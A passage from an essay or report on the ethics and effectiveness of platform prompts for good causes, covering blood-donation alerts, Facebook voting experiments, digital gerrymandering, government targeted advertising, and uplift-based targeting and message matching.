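| No encouragement | 59.4% |
| Randomly assigned encouragement | 66.6% |
| Self-chosen encouragement | 69.7% |

Students who chose their encouragement did somewhat better than those who received none, though the difference fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07). Lipman and colleagues report a p-value of 0.15 for the more relevant comparison, between chosen and assigned encouragement, but that figure appears to come from a test of all three groups together. Comparing just the two gives a p-value of about 0.4 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +10 percentage points for the benefit of choosing. The experiment is therefore compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

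The study was too small to detect a difference of 3 points. The researchers had set its size using a pilot with 127 students, in which choosing seemed to have a much larger effect. They also always listed the options in the same order, and more students in the choice group later abandoned the survey. Each student made only one choice, whereas a donor might receive alerts for years. Lipman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who could choose their own health programme were less likely to drop out, so the benefits of choice may take longer to appear.

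One exploratory result could support predicting people's preferences instead of asking about them. The researchers trained a model on the students who had chosen their encouragement, then used it to predict what the randomly assigned students would have picked. Those who happened to receive the encouragement predicted for them made healthier choices. If this holds up, a good match between person and prompt may be what matters, and a platform might achieve that without asking anyone. But a platform that asks doesn't need to collect 20 personal characteristics or guess what each person would want.

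The experiment also differs from prosocial prompting in that the students were choosing how to improve their own diets, and half of them preferred the option that paid them. They could choose the type of encouragement but couldn't choose to have none, so the study didn't test consent to being nudged. A better test for blood alerts would let donors set the cause, frequency and style, include "never" as an option, and count donations over at least a year.

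Donors' choices would also go out of date. Someone who asks for monthly alerts may later fall ill, move away or lose interest, so the platform would have to make the settings easy to change. And Farah could choose only from the causes the platform decided to list.

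## The objection that platforms should not choose which causes to promote

The private company that draws up Farah's list of causes decides whose need she hears about and who else to ask. Patients, charities and users didn't appoint the company to do this, and they can't vote it out. The objection concerns legitimacy, meaning the company's right to hold this power, so it applies even if every prompt is honest, welcome and effective.

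In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) raise this objection to all systems that use people's data to influence them. They accept that such a system usually has little chance of changing what any one person does, so it rarely wrongs anyone gravely. But when it has that small chance with each of millions of people, it can change what the whole group does. They call this stochastic manipulation, and they worry mainly that it gives a few people power over everyone else.

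They also argue that individual consent does little to make this power legitimate. One person's data is worth very little, so it is reasonable to trade it for a free service. But millions of these trades give a company the power to predict and influence people, which no community agreed to. Opt-in alerts have the same limit, because Farah can agree to receive them but can't agree on behalf of a patient whose hospital the platform leaves out.

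The business ethicist Rebecca Ruehle argues in *The Moral Permissibility of Digital Nudging in the Workplace* (2023) that employers should justify a nudge before they use it and give employees a way to challenge it afterwards. She calls the second step legitimation. It matters because people who can't challenge a decision are subject to someone else's will, even if the decision was made for a good reason. Her argument is about workers, who can't easily avoid their employer's software. Platform users can leave more easily, but a hospital that depends on a platform for donors is in much the same position as the workers. On this view, Facebook would owe the hospital an explanation of its matching rule and a way to contest it.

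### Two experiments on voting

The best evidence that platforms have this kind of power comes from elections. In Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, academics and Facebook employees report an experiment on American adults who opened Facebook on November 2, 2010, the day of the congressional elections. They assigned users at random to three groups:

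| Group | Users | What they saw at the top of their news feed |
|---|---|---|
| Social message | 60,055,176 | Encouragement to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of people who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had |
| Informational message | 611,044 | The same without the friends' pictures |
| Control | 613,096 | No message |

In the social group, 20.04% of people clicked the button, compared with 17.96% in the informational group. Some may have clicked only to look like voters, so the researchers also checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher in the social group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72. The informational message had an estimated effect of zero, but the data don't rule out a small effect.

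Bond and colleagues estimate that the social message led directly to about 60,000 extra votes. They counted no effect on users they couldn't match to a voting record, which is why the estimate is lower than 0.39% of 60 million, or about 234,000. They estimate that another 280,000 people voted because a close friend had received the message, which brings the total to 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. Each close friend who received it raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points. They defined close friendships as the fifth with the most interaction on Facebook, and found no effect on turnout through other friends.

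The spillover is less certain than the total suggests. The per-friend estimate is 0.22 points, only modestly above the estimates of up to about 0.17 that chance alone would often produce. The researchers also describe their cut-off for close friends as arbitrary.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a follow-up from the 2012 presidential election. Facebook separately varied a banner above the news feed and stories within the feed about friends who had voted. It gave both to 96% of users and neither to 1%. Among the 15 million people the researchers matched to voting records, turnout was 74.08% with both and 73.91% with neither, but the difference was not statistically significant. After they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that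 there were 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through close friends.

Both direct estimates are small, at two to four extra votes per 1,000 people, but an effect of that size could decide a close election. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

A more recent experiment suggests larger effects, but its evidence is weaker. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026), in *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, showed 534 American voters a simulated Facebook feed about special elections, and gave half of them three reminders to vote in an invented one. The number planning to vote rose from 141 to 162 among the 267 people who saw reminders, and from 146 to 156 among the 267 who didn't. The researchers report that these increases, of 14.9% and 6.8%, are significantly different. However, when we use the paper's test statistics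 to work out how many people changed their minds in each direction, the difference between the groups has a z-score of only about 1.6, which is not statistically significant. The experiment also measured only intentions to vote.

Its other, stronger result concerns a public borrowing measure. The number of people who would vote for the measure rose from 68 to 103 with the reminders, and from 64 to 65 without them. One reminder mentioned a natural disaster in the participant's own state, which may have made public spending seem more urgent. The wording of a call to vote can therefore affect how people vote as well as whether they do.

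### Digital gerrymandering

In 2010 and 2012 Facebook chose at random which users would not get a reminder to vote. In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (The New Republic, 2014), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain imagines a case where the choice is not random. In his hypothetical, Mark Zuckerberg favours a candidate, predicts users' politics from what they "like", and sends the reminder to everyone except users likely to oppose that candidate. Every reminder is accurate and nobody loses the right to vote, but the candidate may win because of who was reminded.

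Zittrain calls this digital gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. He defines it as a site distributing information in a way that serves its own ideological agenda. The risk of angry users leaving would usually restrain a site, but the people with the best reason to complain here never got the reminder and may not know it existed. Epstein and colleagues add that a party can respond to a rival's billboard by buying its own, but nobody outside the company can counter a platform's prompts with similar ones.

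A platform can have the same effect on an election without any political motive. Suppose 500,000 of its users live in one state, half supporting party A and half party B. Without reminders, B wins by 537 votes. A reminder raises the chance of voting by 0.6 percentage points for responsive users and by 0.2 points for the rest. A's supporters are younger and use the app more, so 70% of them are responsive, compared with 30% of B's. The average increase is 0.4 points, almost the same as in the 2010 experiment.

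| Who gets the reminder | Reminders | Extra votes for A | Extra votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | B wins by 537 |
| Half of users, at random | 250,000 | 600 | 400 | B wins by 337 |
| Everyone | 500,000 | 1,200 | 800 | B wins by 137 |
| The responsive half | 250,000 | 1,050 | 450 | A wins by 63 |

The platform sends its 250,000 reminders to the responsive users because that produces 1,500 extra votes, compared with 1,000 if it sent them at random. It doesn't know or ask which party anyone supports. This isn't digital gerrymandering by Zittrain's definition, since the platform has no ideological agenda, but B's supporters still lose the election.

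The table also shows that a uniform policy isn't neutral in its results. Reminding everyone cuts B's lead by 400 votes because A's supporters respond more. Still, a good reason to prefer it for voting is that each citizen gets the same reminder, or the same chance of one, and any difference comes from how people respond. Under the targeting rule, the platform reminds 70% of A's supporters and 30% of B's.

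Checking a targeting rule for this kind of bias would also be awkward, because somebody would need to know or predict which party users support, and many users would object to that more than to the reminders. It is simpler for platforms not to target reminders to vote.

### Blood, disasters, vaccines and contested causes

An election is unusual because one side's gain is the other side's loss. The winners may also regulate the platform, which gives it a stake in the result. Neither is true of blood donation. If a model finds ten more donors in one party than in the other, it makes no difference to the patients, and no one is worse off. Most people also agree that hospitals should have enough blood.

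The objection still partly applies to blood donation when the platform chooses between recipients, because a rule that sends donors to one hospital can leave another without any. The choice of donors may also matter, because some patients need blood that closely matches their own, and matches are more common within the same ethnic group. If a model mostly selects donors from one group, patients from another may not get enough suitable blood even if total donations rise.

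People agree that disaster victims should be helped, but they disagree about which disasters should come first. A platform that prompts its users about an earthquake in one country and ignores a famine in another has judged whose suffering deserves attention. Some of the money it raises for the earthquake might otherwise have gone to famine relief. A rule fixed in advance, such as prompting users about every disaster that displaces more than a certain number of people, would at least stop the company from choosing case by case.

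On vaccination, platforms can follow public health agencies, which already decide which vaccines to recommend and to whom. A platform that passes on their reminders isn't setting the goal itself. But some people firmly reject vaccination, and the request concerns their own bodies. A platform that also works out which doubters it can persuade, and how, is doing more than passing on an official message.

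Charities that campaign on abortion, guns or religion are the hardest case. People disagree about whether these charities do good or harm, so a platform that prompts users to fund one takes a side. It could avoid this by letting users choose to follow such charities and sending no prompts of its own about them. But it would still have to decide which causes are contested, and a refugee charity might be uncontroversial in one country and divisive in another.

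The objection is strong for voting and contested charities but weaker for blood donation, at least where an outside body decides when blood is needed. A company that builds one system for all good causes and ranks every request by predicted uplift ignores this difference, because it treats a reminder to vote the same way as an appeal for blood during a shortage.

### What the platform gains

Benn and Lazar note that platforms usually want to give users something they value and also to hold their attention in order to show them more advertisements. Prosocial prompts can serve both aims. In 2012 Facebook also sent phone notifications about Election Day, and Jones and colleagues found that these led some people to log in who otherwise wouldn't have. As a result, the researchers could no longer fairly compare the people who had logged in. Each extra visit also gave Facebook another chance to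 show advertisements, though nothing in the study suggests that it sent the notifications for that reason.

Help can be useful even when the motive is mixed. A supermarket may give to a food bank for the publicity, and people still get to eat. Problems arise when helping people conflicts with the platform's own interests. If an alert includes the blood bank's phone number, Farah can call without opening the app, which is better for the hospital. The platform may benefit more from an alert that says only "Someone near you needs blood", because she has to open the app to find out more.

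Ruehle describes a similar conflict in ride-hailing apps. A driver who tries to log off may see a message that only two more rides are needed to match last week's earnings. The message looks helpful, but the company sends it just when the driver has decided to go home. A social platform could likewise send its blood alerts mostly to people who haven't opened the app for a while. The hospital would get some donors, but the company would have chosen whom to ask based on its own need for visits.

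Good works also improve a company's reputation. *Influence government* (Collier, Flynn and colleagues, 2022) reports that large platforms, under pressure over the harms they contribute to, have occasionally given public bodies free advertising space. This helps the public bodies, but a company that cares about its image has a reason to prefer popular causes, and might promote blood donation for sick children before help for people leaving prison. A platform could reduce these conflicts by judging its prompts on donations instead of visits and by letting someone else choose the causes.

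### When governments choose the causes

Public bodies are the obvious candidates to choose causes instead, and in the UK they already use the platforms' targeting tools. Collier and colleagues examined 154 public documents and web pages about this practice. In a 2015 campaign on the dating app Tinder, fake celebrity profiles matched with young people and then invited them to register as organ donors. The Home Office sent fire safety advertisements to the smart speakers of people whose purchase data showed they had recently bought candles. Public bodies and their contractors are more likely to publicise campaigns that went well, so these documents probably make the practice look more successful than it is.

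*Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) identified 15,325 such advertisements from 363 public advertisers in Meta's Ad Library, a searchable record of advertising on its platforms. Some were aimed at fewer than a hundred people and others at more than a million. Many were about health, especially vaccination and Covid.

An elected government has a much better claim than Meta to decide that a country needs more organ donors. But when a government buys an advertisement, Meta still partly chooses who sees it. Meta's system runs an auction for each advertising space, predicts who will respond, and may move the advertisement away from the audience the buyer chose. Collier and colleagues compare choosing an audience to prompting an AI model, because the buyer can't be sure of the result.

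Governments also abuse influence. The Home Office secretly funded SuperSisters, a culture website for Muslim teenagers, and the funding caused a scandal when it came out. According to Edinburgh Napier University, a study of police campaigns found that Police Scotland had avoided many of the more invasive methods, but it found examples of "serious harm and ethical breaches" elsewhere in the UK. Benn and Lazar think that giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse than leaving it with technology companies, because governments already have so much power over us.

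Targeting also makes these campaigns harder for the public to criticise. A researcher quoted by the University of Edinburgh points out that people noticed the Home Office's "go home" vans because they drove through public streets. An advertisement on a phone may reach only the people it targets. Laux (2021), in *Should we worry about the government nudging us with personalised advertising?*, makes the same point and urges governments not to rely heavily on targeted advertising, even for causes such as organ donation. People who associate such advertising with companies trying to exploit them may come to trust their government less. This risk is plausible, but Laux does not measure it. He also says the Tinder campaign almost doubled registrations, but gives no comparison group.

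Benn and Lazar warn mainly about governments getting direct access to data and systems, which a blood service doesn't need. It can tell the platform which blood types are short and where, and the platform can notify people who have signed up without telling the service who they are. This lets the service decide what is needed without either side getting the other's data.

### Published rules and the cost of sending nothing

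The platform would still decide whom to alert, so the public needs a way to check its decisions. Zittrain opposes new laws against digital gerrymandering, partly because American companies have a constitutional right to decide how they present content. He prefers the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of information fiduciaries, companies that accept duties to their users like those that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. These companies would promise not to personalise content to serve their own ideological goals. They would also automatically record new uses of personal data and let users see their feed without personalisation. Governments could encourage companies to join with tax breaks or legal immunities. The scheme's weakness is that it is voluntary, so a company that wanted to influence an election could decline to join.

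According to the University of Edinburgh, the Scottish police study recommended an open register of public bodies' digital campaigns, including how they targeted people. A similar register would work for platforms. An entry might show that a blood service requested the alerts, that they went to registered donors within 15 km, and that the model used the date of each donor's last response but not how many friends they had. A hospital or patients' group could then see the targeting rule and object to it, which is the second half of what Ruehle asks for.

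A register's usefulness depends on what it records. Meta's Ad Library goes further than most, but Collier and colleagues warn that it is incomplete and that researchers see only what Meta decides to release. It also records advertisements, so a platform's own notifications would need a separate record. That record would have to include the people who were eligible but got nothing, because the bias in the election example above shows up only when we compare them with the people who got a reminder. Epstein and colleagues instead record what platforms show a panel of more than 16,000 American voters, with the voters' permission. This doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, though a panel of that size could miss a campaign aimed at a few hundred people.

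A platform could avoid the charge of favouring causes by sending no prompts at all, but patients who would have received blood may then have to wait for it. Neither they nor the hospitals chose the platform's policy. Sending no prompts is also more harmful once people have come to rely on them. A blood bank that has stopped recruiting donors in other ways could face a serious shortage if the company drops the tool, which it can do at any time.

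A platform that promotes a cause is like a passer-by who directs traffic after a crash. She has no authority to do it, but drivers are better off if she does, and she should let the police take over when they arrive. A platform can reasonably pass on an urgent request for blood without waiting for a perfect system of oversight. But where a blood service can decide what blood is needed, the platform has no good reason to keep that decision for itself.

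## Does predicting whom to prompt bring more help than prompting everyone?

Once a blood service has decided what blood it needs, a platform still has to decide whether to alert every eligible donor or only some. If alerts cost nothing and never put anyone off, it should alert everyone, because each alert would either make a donation more likely or make no difference. Even if the platform could predict perfectly which alerts would make no difference, it would have no reason to withhold them.

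Choosing whom to prompt can pay only if prompts cost money or attention, if they make some people less likely to help, or if the sender can't send as many as it wants. The earlier formula for net benefit shows where to draw the line. Prompting someone with profile x is worthwhile if:

uplift(x) > i(x) ÷ (b − c(x))

With the values used earlier for Ben (a donation worth b = 100, a donating burden of c = 10 and an interruption burden of i = 1), the cut-off is an uplift of about 1.1 percentage points. If the interruption burden is a tenth as large, the cut-off falls to about 0.1 points, and almost anyone who responds at all is worth prompting.

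### What a uniform prompt achieves

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compares two sets of randomised trials of nudges. One set came from academic journals and the other from two American nudge units, teams that apply behavioural science to government services. The units shared the results of all their trials, most of them unpublished.

| | Journal trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
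| Number of trials | 26 | 126 |
| Average rate of action without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase (percentage points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |

Publication bias can explain the whole gap. A trial with 484 people per nudge can reliably detect only an increase of about 6 points. If the true effect is 1 or 2 points, such a trial will usually find nothing significant, and any significant increase it does find will exaggerate the effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result have only about a 10% chance of being published. Correcting for this lowers the average in the journals to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. Differences in the nudges may also matter, since the journal trials more often involved in-person contact.

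The nudge-unit figure is the better guide to notifications, because those teams mostly sent letters and emails to large numbers of people. Their average effect of 1.4 percentage points means one extra action for every 71 people nudged. That is only just above the cut-off of 1.1 points in the example, so fairly small differences between people could determine whether many of them are worth prompting.

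### Estimating uplift with a causal forest

A platform can look for those differences with a causal forest, a method that averages the results of many decision trees. It works in five steps:

1. The platform chooses at random who gets the prompt, and records who acts.
2. An algorithm splits people into groups by characteristics such as age or past donations. At each split it picks the characteristic that makes the estimated uplift differ most between the groups, and it stops when the groups get too small.
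3. The algorithm repeats this on thousands of random samples of the data, which produces thousands of slightly different trees.
4. To estimate Farah's uplift, the algorithm gives each person in the data a weight according to how often that person lands in the same group as her. It then takes the weighted rate of action among people who got the prompt and subtracts the weighted rate among those who didn't.
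5. The platform ranks a fresh set of people by estimated uplift, and checks whether the prompt really had more effect on those near the top.

Suppose a blood service has data on 4,000 people, half of whom got an alert. Among the 2,000 who gave blood in the past year, 12% of those alerted and 8% of the others donate, an uplift of 4 percentage points. Among the remaining 2,000, the rates are 2.5% and 2%, an uplift of 0.5 points. If splitting people by age gives uplifts of 2.5 and 2 points, the tree splits on past donation first.

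The last step matters because these estimates are noisy. Even with 1,000 recent donors alerted and 1,000 left alone, the 4-point estimate has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. An algorithm that examines hundreds of groups will find some that look responsive only by chance.

Athey and colleagues guarded against this in their study of financial-aid reminders by dividing the students into ten groups. They trained the forest on nine groups, used it to rank the students in the tenth, and repeated this until they had ranked everyone. Because the original experiment had assigned reminders at random, they could then estimate what any targeting rule would have achieved. Among the students the rule would remind, they looked at those who had received reminders, and among the rest they looked at those who had not.

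The forest detected real differences between students, but these were only about 55% to 79% as large as it predicted.

### A reminder that costs almost nothing

The students attended community colleges in New York City and had not renewed their applications for federal aid. All got the colleges' usual emails. A randomly chosen group also got texts and emails that encouraged them to make a plan and think about what they stood to lose. The extra messages raised the share who applied by the June deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017, from 37% to 43%, and by 12.1 points in 2018, from 38% to 50%.

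Athey and colleagues then asked how much of the 2017 gain the colleges would have kept if they had reminded only half of the students:

| Which half gets the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | 50% |
| Students with the highest uplift according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Students with the highest uplift according to a simpler model | About 75% |

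The common shortcut of helping those who seem to need it most did worse than a lottery. The simpler model shows why. It first predicts each student's baseline probability, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor:

odds with a reminder = k × odds without one

The odds are the probability of applying divided by the probability of not applying. If k is 1.3, a student with a baseline of 5% rises to 6.4%, one at 50% rises to 56.5%, and one at 90% rises to 92.1%. Students in the middle gain most because they are close to acting and still have room to change. This model probably beat the forest because baselines are much easier to predict than uplifts, so its predictions were less noisy.

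Even so, the best policy in this experiment was to remind everyone. With 10,000 students, reminding them all brings in about 640 extra applications by the deadline, and reminding only the best-chosen half brings in about 480. Reminding the other 5,000 therefore adds about 160, an uplift of 3.2 percentage points, which is still more than twice the nudge-unit average. Athey and colleagues accept that targeting has limited value here. Reminders cost little to send and there was no sign that they put anyone off, so the main benefit of targeting would have been to spare some students messages that would do little for them.

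In blood donation, by contrast, almost everyone has a low probability of acting. Facebook's model predicted mostly response probabilities under 10%. If an alert multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, then at such low probabilities uplift rises with the baseline, so the donors most likely to respond also have the most uplift. Ranking donors by response probability would then work much better than it did in the example of Ana, Ben and Chen. But this assumption about odds can fail, as it seems to have with Instagram's digest, so a platform would still need to test it.

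### Prompts that cost money

Senders who pay for each prompt have a stronger reason to be selective. *Optimal Targeting in Fundraising* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with a Catholic Church fundraiser in Germany that writes once a year to all the church members in its area. In 2014, randomly chosen letters included a gift of three folded cards showing flowers painted by Albrecht Dürer, which added €1.16 to the cost of each letter. The experiment covered almost 20,000 people, of whom only 2,354 had ever donated.

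Among these past donors, the gift raised the average donation by about €1.22, barely enough to cover the gift's cost. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −€1.03 to €3.47. Someone who looked only at this average might have dropped the gift.

Cagala and colleagues instead trained a small decision tree to find the targeting rule that would raise the most money after paying for the gifts, and tested it on people left out of the training. The rule gave the gift to a third of past donors and raised an estimated €17.61 per person after costs. This was 13.8% more than giving the gift to all of them and 14.3% (plausibly 4% to 25%) more than giving it to none. Among people who had never donated, the gift raised only €0.19 on average. The best rule gave it to 1.4% of them and raised no more than sending no gifts.

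These percentages don't apply directly to notifications. Everyone in the experiment got a letter asking for money, so it tested who should get a gift, not who should be asked. The rule also beat giving everyone the gift by €2.14 per person, but about €0.78 of that was money saved on cards, because two-thirds of past donors didn't get the gift.

The other €1.36 would have to come from larger donations. This implies that the gift reduced giving by about €2 on average among the people the rule left out, perhaps because some donors dislike a charity spending money on presents. If so, choosing recipients would raise more money even if the cards were free. But €1.36 is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance. Notifications are nearly free, so the case for choosing recipients depends on whether they put some people off in the same way. A plain alert about a blood shortage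 seems less likely to do this than an unrequested gift, at least the first time.

The fundraiser wouldn't need detailed donation histories to use such a rule. Cagala and colleagues got the full benefit from knowing who had donated before and from public map data, such as the number of restaurants and churches within 300 metres of each person's home. This information is less intrusive than a record of everything someone has clicked on, although people might still be surprised that the number of restaurants near their home affected the post they received.

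Selection made a bigger difference in a study of home energy reports, which compare a household's electricity use with that of similar neighbours. In *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, Knittel and Stolper (2025) analysed experiments by Eversource, a New England utility, that covered about 900,000 households. The reports cut electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month, or 1%. Knittel and Stolper put the cost of producing electricity, including environmental harm, at $0.065 per kilowatt-hour, so the average household's reduction was worth 9 × 12 × 0.065 = $7.02 a year. Sending the reports cost about $7 per household a year.

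When the average is this close to the cut-off, many people fall on each side of it. Predicted savings ranged from about 1 to 33 kilowatt-hours a month. In a test on 123,698 households, Eversource had sent reports to 102,853, while the causal forest selected only 66,256. Its selection raised the estimated net benefit from $0.58 to $2.79 per household, counting what people would pay to receive the reports. A rule based only on past electricity use fell about 9% short of the causal forest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

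### People whom a prompt can't move

Some people can't respond to a prompt because they have nothing to respond with. In 2016 an experiment in New Mexico tested messages on the website where people claim unemployment benefits each week. Claimants must say whether they worked in the previous week, since any earnings reduce their benefits. Some of those who reported no work then saw a message, such as one saying that nearly everyone in their county reports earnings accurately or one warning them about audits.

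The experiment covered 9,833 claimants. On average, the messages raised the share of claims that reported work by 0.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. An algorithm had also scored each claim from 1 to 100 for fraud risk. Among claims that scored 80 or above, 7.1% reported work with the messages and 3.5% without them. The messages had no clear benefit at lower scores.

The website showed the messages at random to claimants with all scores, and the analysis compared the scores afterwards. Prompting everyone, without algorithmic targeting, therefore produced the whole increase among high-risk claimants. Targeting would have spared the others a pop-up, but it would have produced more honest reports only if the messages discouraged reporting among claimants with lower scores, and the experiment provides no firm evidence that they did.

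The score was useful because it picked out claimants who probably had earnings to declare. Blood services also need to leave out donors who gave too recently or live too far away, but they can identify most of them from the date of their last donation and their postcode. A comparison between a predictive model and a uniform policy should first use this kind of basic information to exclude such people from the uniform policy. Otherwise the model will get credit for leaving out people whom nobody would have prompted.

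Other people could act but don't much want to. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analysed 123 trials with more than 20 million people, and found that nudges had the largest effects where about 30% of people would have acted anyway. Effects were smaller where that share was much lower or much higher. This fits the model of the financial-aid reminders, but the comparison is weak evidence about individuals because the trials tested different nudges for different behaviours.

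Two of their own trials give better evidence. UCLA Health, a Californian healthcare provider, texted patients to invite them to book a Covid vaccination. The first reminder raised the share of patients vaccinated at its clinics within four weeks by 2.8 percentage points. A second, sent to patients who still hadn't booked, raised it by only 0.8 points. The reminders worked better on patients who had recently had a flu vaccine, and had little or no effect in counties that had voted Republican in 2020.

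A platform that ranked patients by uplift would therefore send fewer reminders to the people most reluctant to get vaccinated. More reminders wouldn't help them much, though sending fewer could look like neglect. They might need a conversation with a doctor they trust, and a low estimated uplift could help a health service decide whom to offer one.

Who responds also depends on what the sender offers. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, a field experiment with more than 10,000 previous donors, lottery tickets increased donations mainly among less motivated donors. Reminders mostly help people who already have a reason to donate, but a material reward can give people a new one. A model trained on responses to reminders may therefore pick the wrong people for a reward.

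### Donations that would have happened elsewhere

Uplift can also look larger than it is if the sender counts too little. Saccardo and colleagues could check California's vaccination register as well as UCLA Health's own records. The first reminder had these effects, in percentage points:

| Vaccinations counted | Within four weeks | Within eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| At UCLA Health | +2.8 | +2.8 |
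| Anywhere in California | +1.0 | +0.5 |

After eight weeks, the reminder had led 2.8 more people per 100 to get vaccinated at UCLA Health, but only about 0.5 more per 100 had been vaccinated anywhere, and that increase was not statistically significant. More than four-fifths of the apparent gain came from people who would otherwise have been vaccinated elsewhere. Getting people vaccinated a few weeks earlier was still valuable during a pandemic, but it is not the same as persuading them to get vaccinated.

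Counting only donations at a hospital's own clinic is a serious problem when the hospital trains an uplift model to target blood donors. People who regularly give at another hospital may be easy to redirect, so the model will rank them near the top, even though redirecting them brings the region no more blood. Choosing at random who gets the alert doesn't fix this, because the model's estimates are correct for the clinic's donations, but the goal is to increase donations across the region.

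Alerts can also change when people donate. A donor who comes in this week because of an alert, instead of next month as planned, must then wait about eight weeks before giving again. The earlier donation helps in a shortage but may not add to the year's total. To measure the net gain, a blood service would have to count donations across all the blood banks in its area for several months.

### What is known about blood donors

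No published trial seems to have randomly assigned blood donors to either a uniform policy or targeting by uplift and then counted donations. Recent experiments have mostly varied the message. Ballicu and Pelligra (2025), in *What motives increase prosocial behavior?*, sent different appeals to 24,839 students, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for money written by people and by language models. Ballicu and Pelligra found a consistent gap between students' willingness to give blood and their actual donations, which is a reason not to train a model on whether people say they will donate or set a reminder.

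*The efficacy of interactive communication interventions for motivating blood donation*, a systematic review of 36 studies, links previous donation to better results. It also found too little good evidence on recruiting new donors to draw reliable conclusions. The link is consistent with prompts working best on people already inclined to give, but past donors also give more without any prompt, so it doesn't show that prompting increases their donations more than other people's.

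Some predictions could help even if they don't identify whom a prompt would persuade. *Artificial intelligence in blood donor management*, a narrative review, describes models that predict which donors a clinic would turn away because their haemoglobin is too low. Inviting those donors later would save them a wasted trip and might protect them from iron deficiency. The blood service already holds the health data it needs for this, and has no reason to share it with a platform.

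A blood service may also want to avoid having more donors than it can use. *Optimizing Donor Outreach for Blood Collection Sessions* (2026) describes a system that uses records from Portugal to choose which donors to invite. The system forecasts how many people will come without an invitation, as a baseline for the whole session. Nobody has yet tested this planning model against simpler invitations in a randomised trial.

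The Portuguese records also point to a drawback of relying on past donors. In the region studied, the number of first-time donors fell from a peak of about 11,500 in 2010 to between 7,400 and 8,400 a year in 2016–2020. A model built to maximise this month's donations will tend to favour past donors, but past donors eventually get too old or ill to donate. A service that selects by uplift should therefore set aside some prompts for people who have never given, even if few of them respond.

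### When selection wins

Suppose a platform has 100,000 eligible donors signed up for alerts. The average uplift is 1.4 percentage points, as in the nudge-unit trials, and the more responsive half accounts for 75% of the gain, as in the best rule for the financial-aid reminders. The uplift is then 2.1 points in that half and 0.7 in the other. Each donation is worth 90 units after subtracting the donor's burden.

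| | Alert everyone | Alert the more responsive half |
|---|---|---|
| Extra donations | 1,400 | 1,050 |
| Net benefit if each interruption costs 0.1 | 116,000 | 89,500 |
| Net benefit if each interruption costs 1 | 26,000 | 44,500 |

In this example, alerting everyone brings in more blood than alerting only the more responsive half, but selection is better overall once the harm from each interruption exceeds 0.63 units. Selection is also better if the platform can send only 50,000 alerts, because it brings in 1,050 extra donations, compared with 700 if recipients are chosen at random. If alerts discouraged the less responsive half from donating, lowering their donation rate by 0.3 percentage points, alerting everyone would bring in only 900 extra donations, and the platform should leave those people out even if interruptions did no other harm.

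The platform also has to find out who is in which half. If it tests this by withholding alerts from half of the donors once, it loses about 700 donations. The test is worth that loss if the platform plans to send alerts for years, but not if interruptions do so little harm that it will end up alerting everyone anyway. The test also needs many people. If about 5% of donors give blood during the test, the difference in uplift between the two halves would be roughly five times its standard error with 100,000 donors, but smaller than its standard error with 2,000. Facebook could easily run such a test, but a local blood bank usually couldn't and would do better to alert everyone who is eligible and lives nearby.

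The same platform might reasonably use both policies. In a rare emergency, each donation is worth more and one more interruption matters little, so the platform should alert every eligible donor within reach. A good estimate of uplift is most useful for routine weekly alerts, where the people who hardly ever respond receive most of the interruptions and provide little of the blood.

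## Does matching the message to the person bring more help?

Once a blood service has chosen whom to alert, it can send everyone the same message or match the message to the donor. For example, it might tell some donors that the hospital is short of blood and thank others for their last donation. Each donor is interrupted once either way, so matching is worthwhile only if it brings in more donations than the best single message.

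The best single message is a demanding comparison for matched messages. Without using any personal data, a sender can test ten messages at random and send everybody the one that works best overall. If researchers instead compare matched messages with an ordinary message, they may credit the personal data with a gain that came from better writing.

### When the best message differs between people

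*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) uses two invented experiments to show that differences between people aren't enough to make matching messages to them worthwhile. A company texts its customers either message A, that a sale ends today, or message B, that only a few items are left. A customer's spending then depends on income, x, which has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

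| | Spending after A | Spending after B | Average if all get A | Average if all get B | Average if matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 22 + 0.5x | 34 − 1.5x | 24.5 | 26.5 | 26.9 |
| Experiment 2 | 17 + 0.5x | 39 − 1.5x | 19.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

In the first experiment, the two messages do equally well at an income of x = 6. Customers with lower incomes spend more after B, and the quarter or so with higher incomes spend more after A. Sending A to that quarter raises their spending by nearly 2 on average, which adds about 0.4 to the average for all customers. In the second experiment, A does better only above x = 11, which is four standard deviations above the average income. Almost nobody has an income that high, so the best matching rule sends everyone B.

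B's advantage over A is 12 − 2x in the first experiment and 22 − 2x in the second, where x is income. Customers differ by the same amount in both, since each extra unit of income reduces the advantage by 2. Only the average advantage changes, from 2 to 12. If a blood service finds that a thank-you message works especially well on younger donors, that alone is no reason to send older donors a different message, because the thank-you might still be the best one for them.

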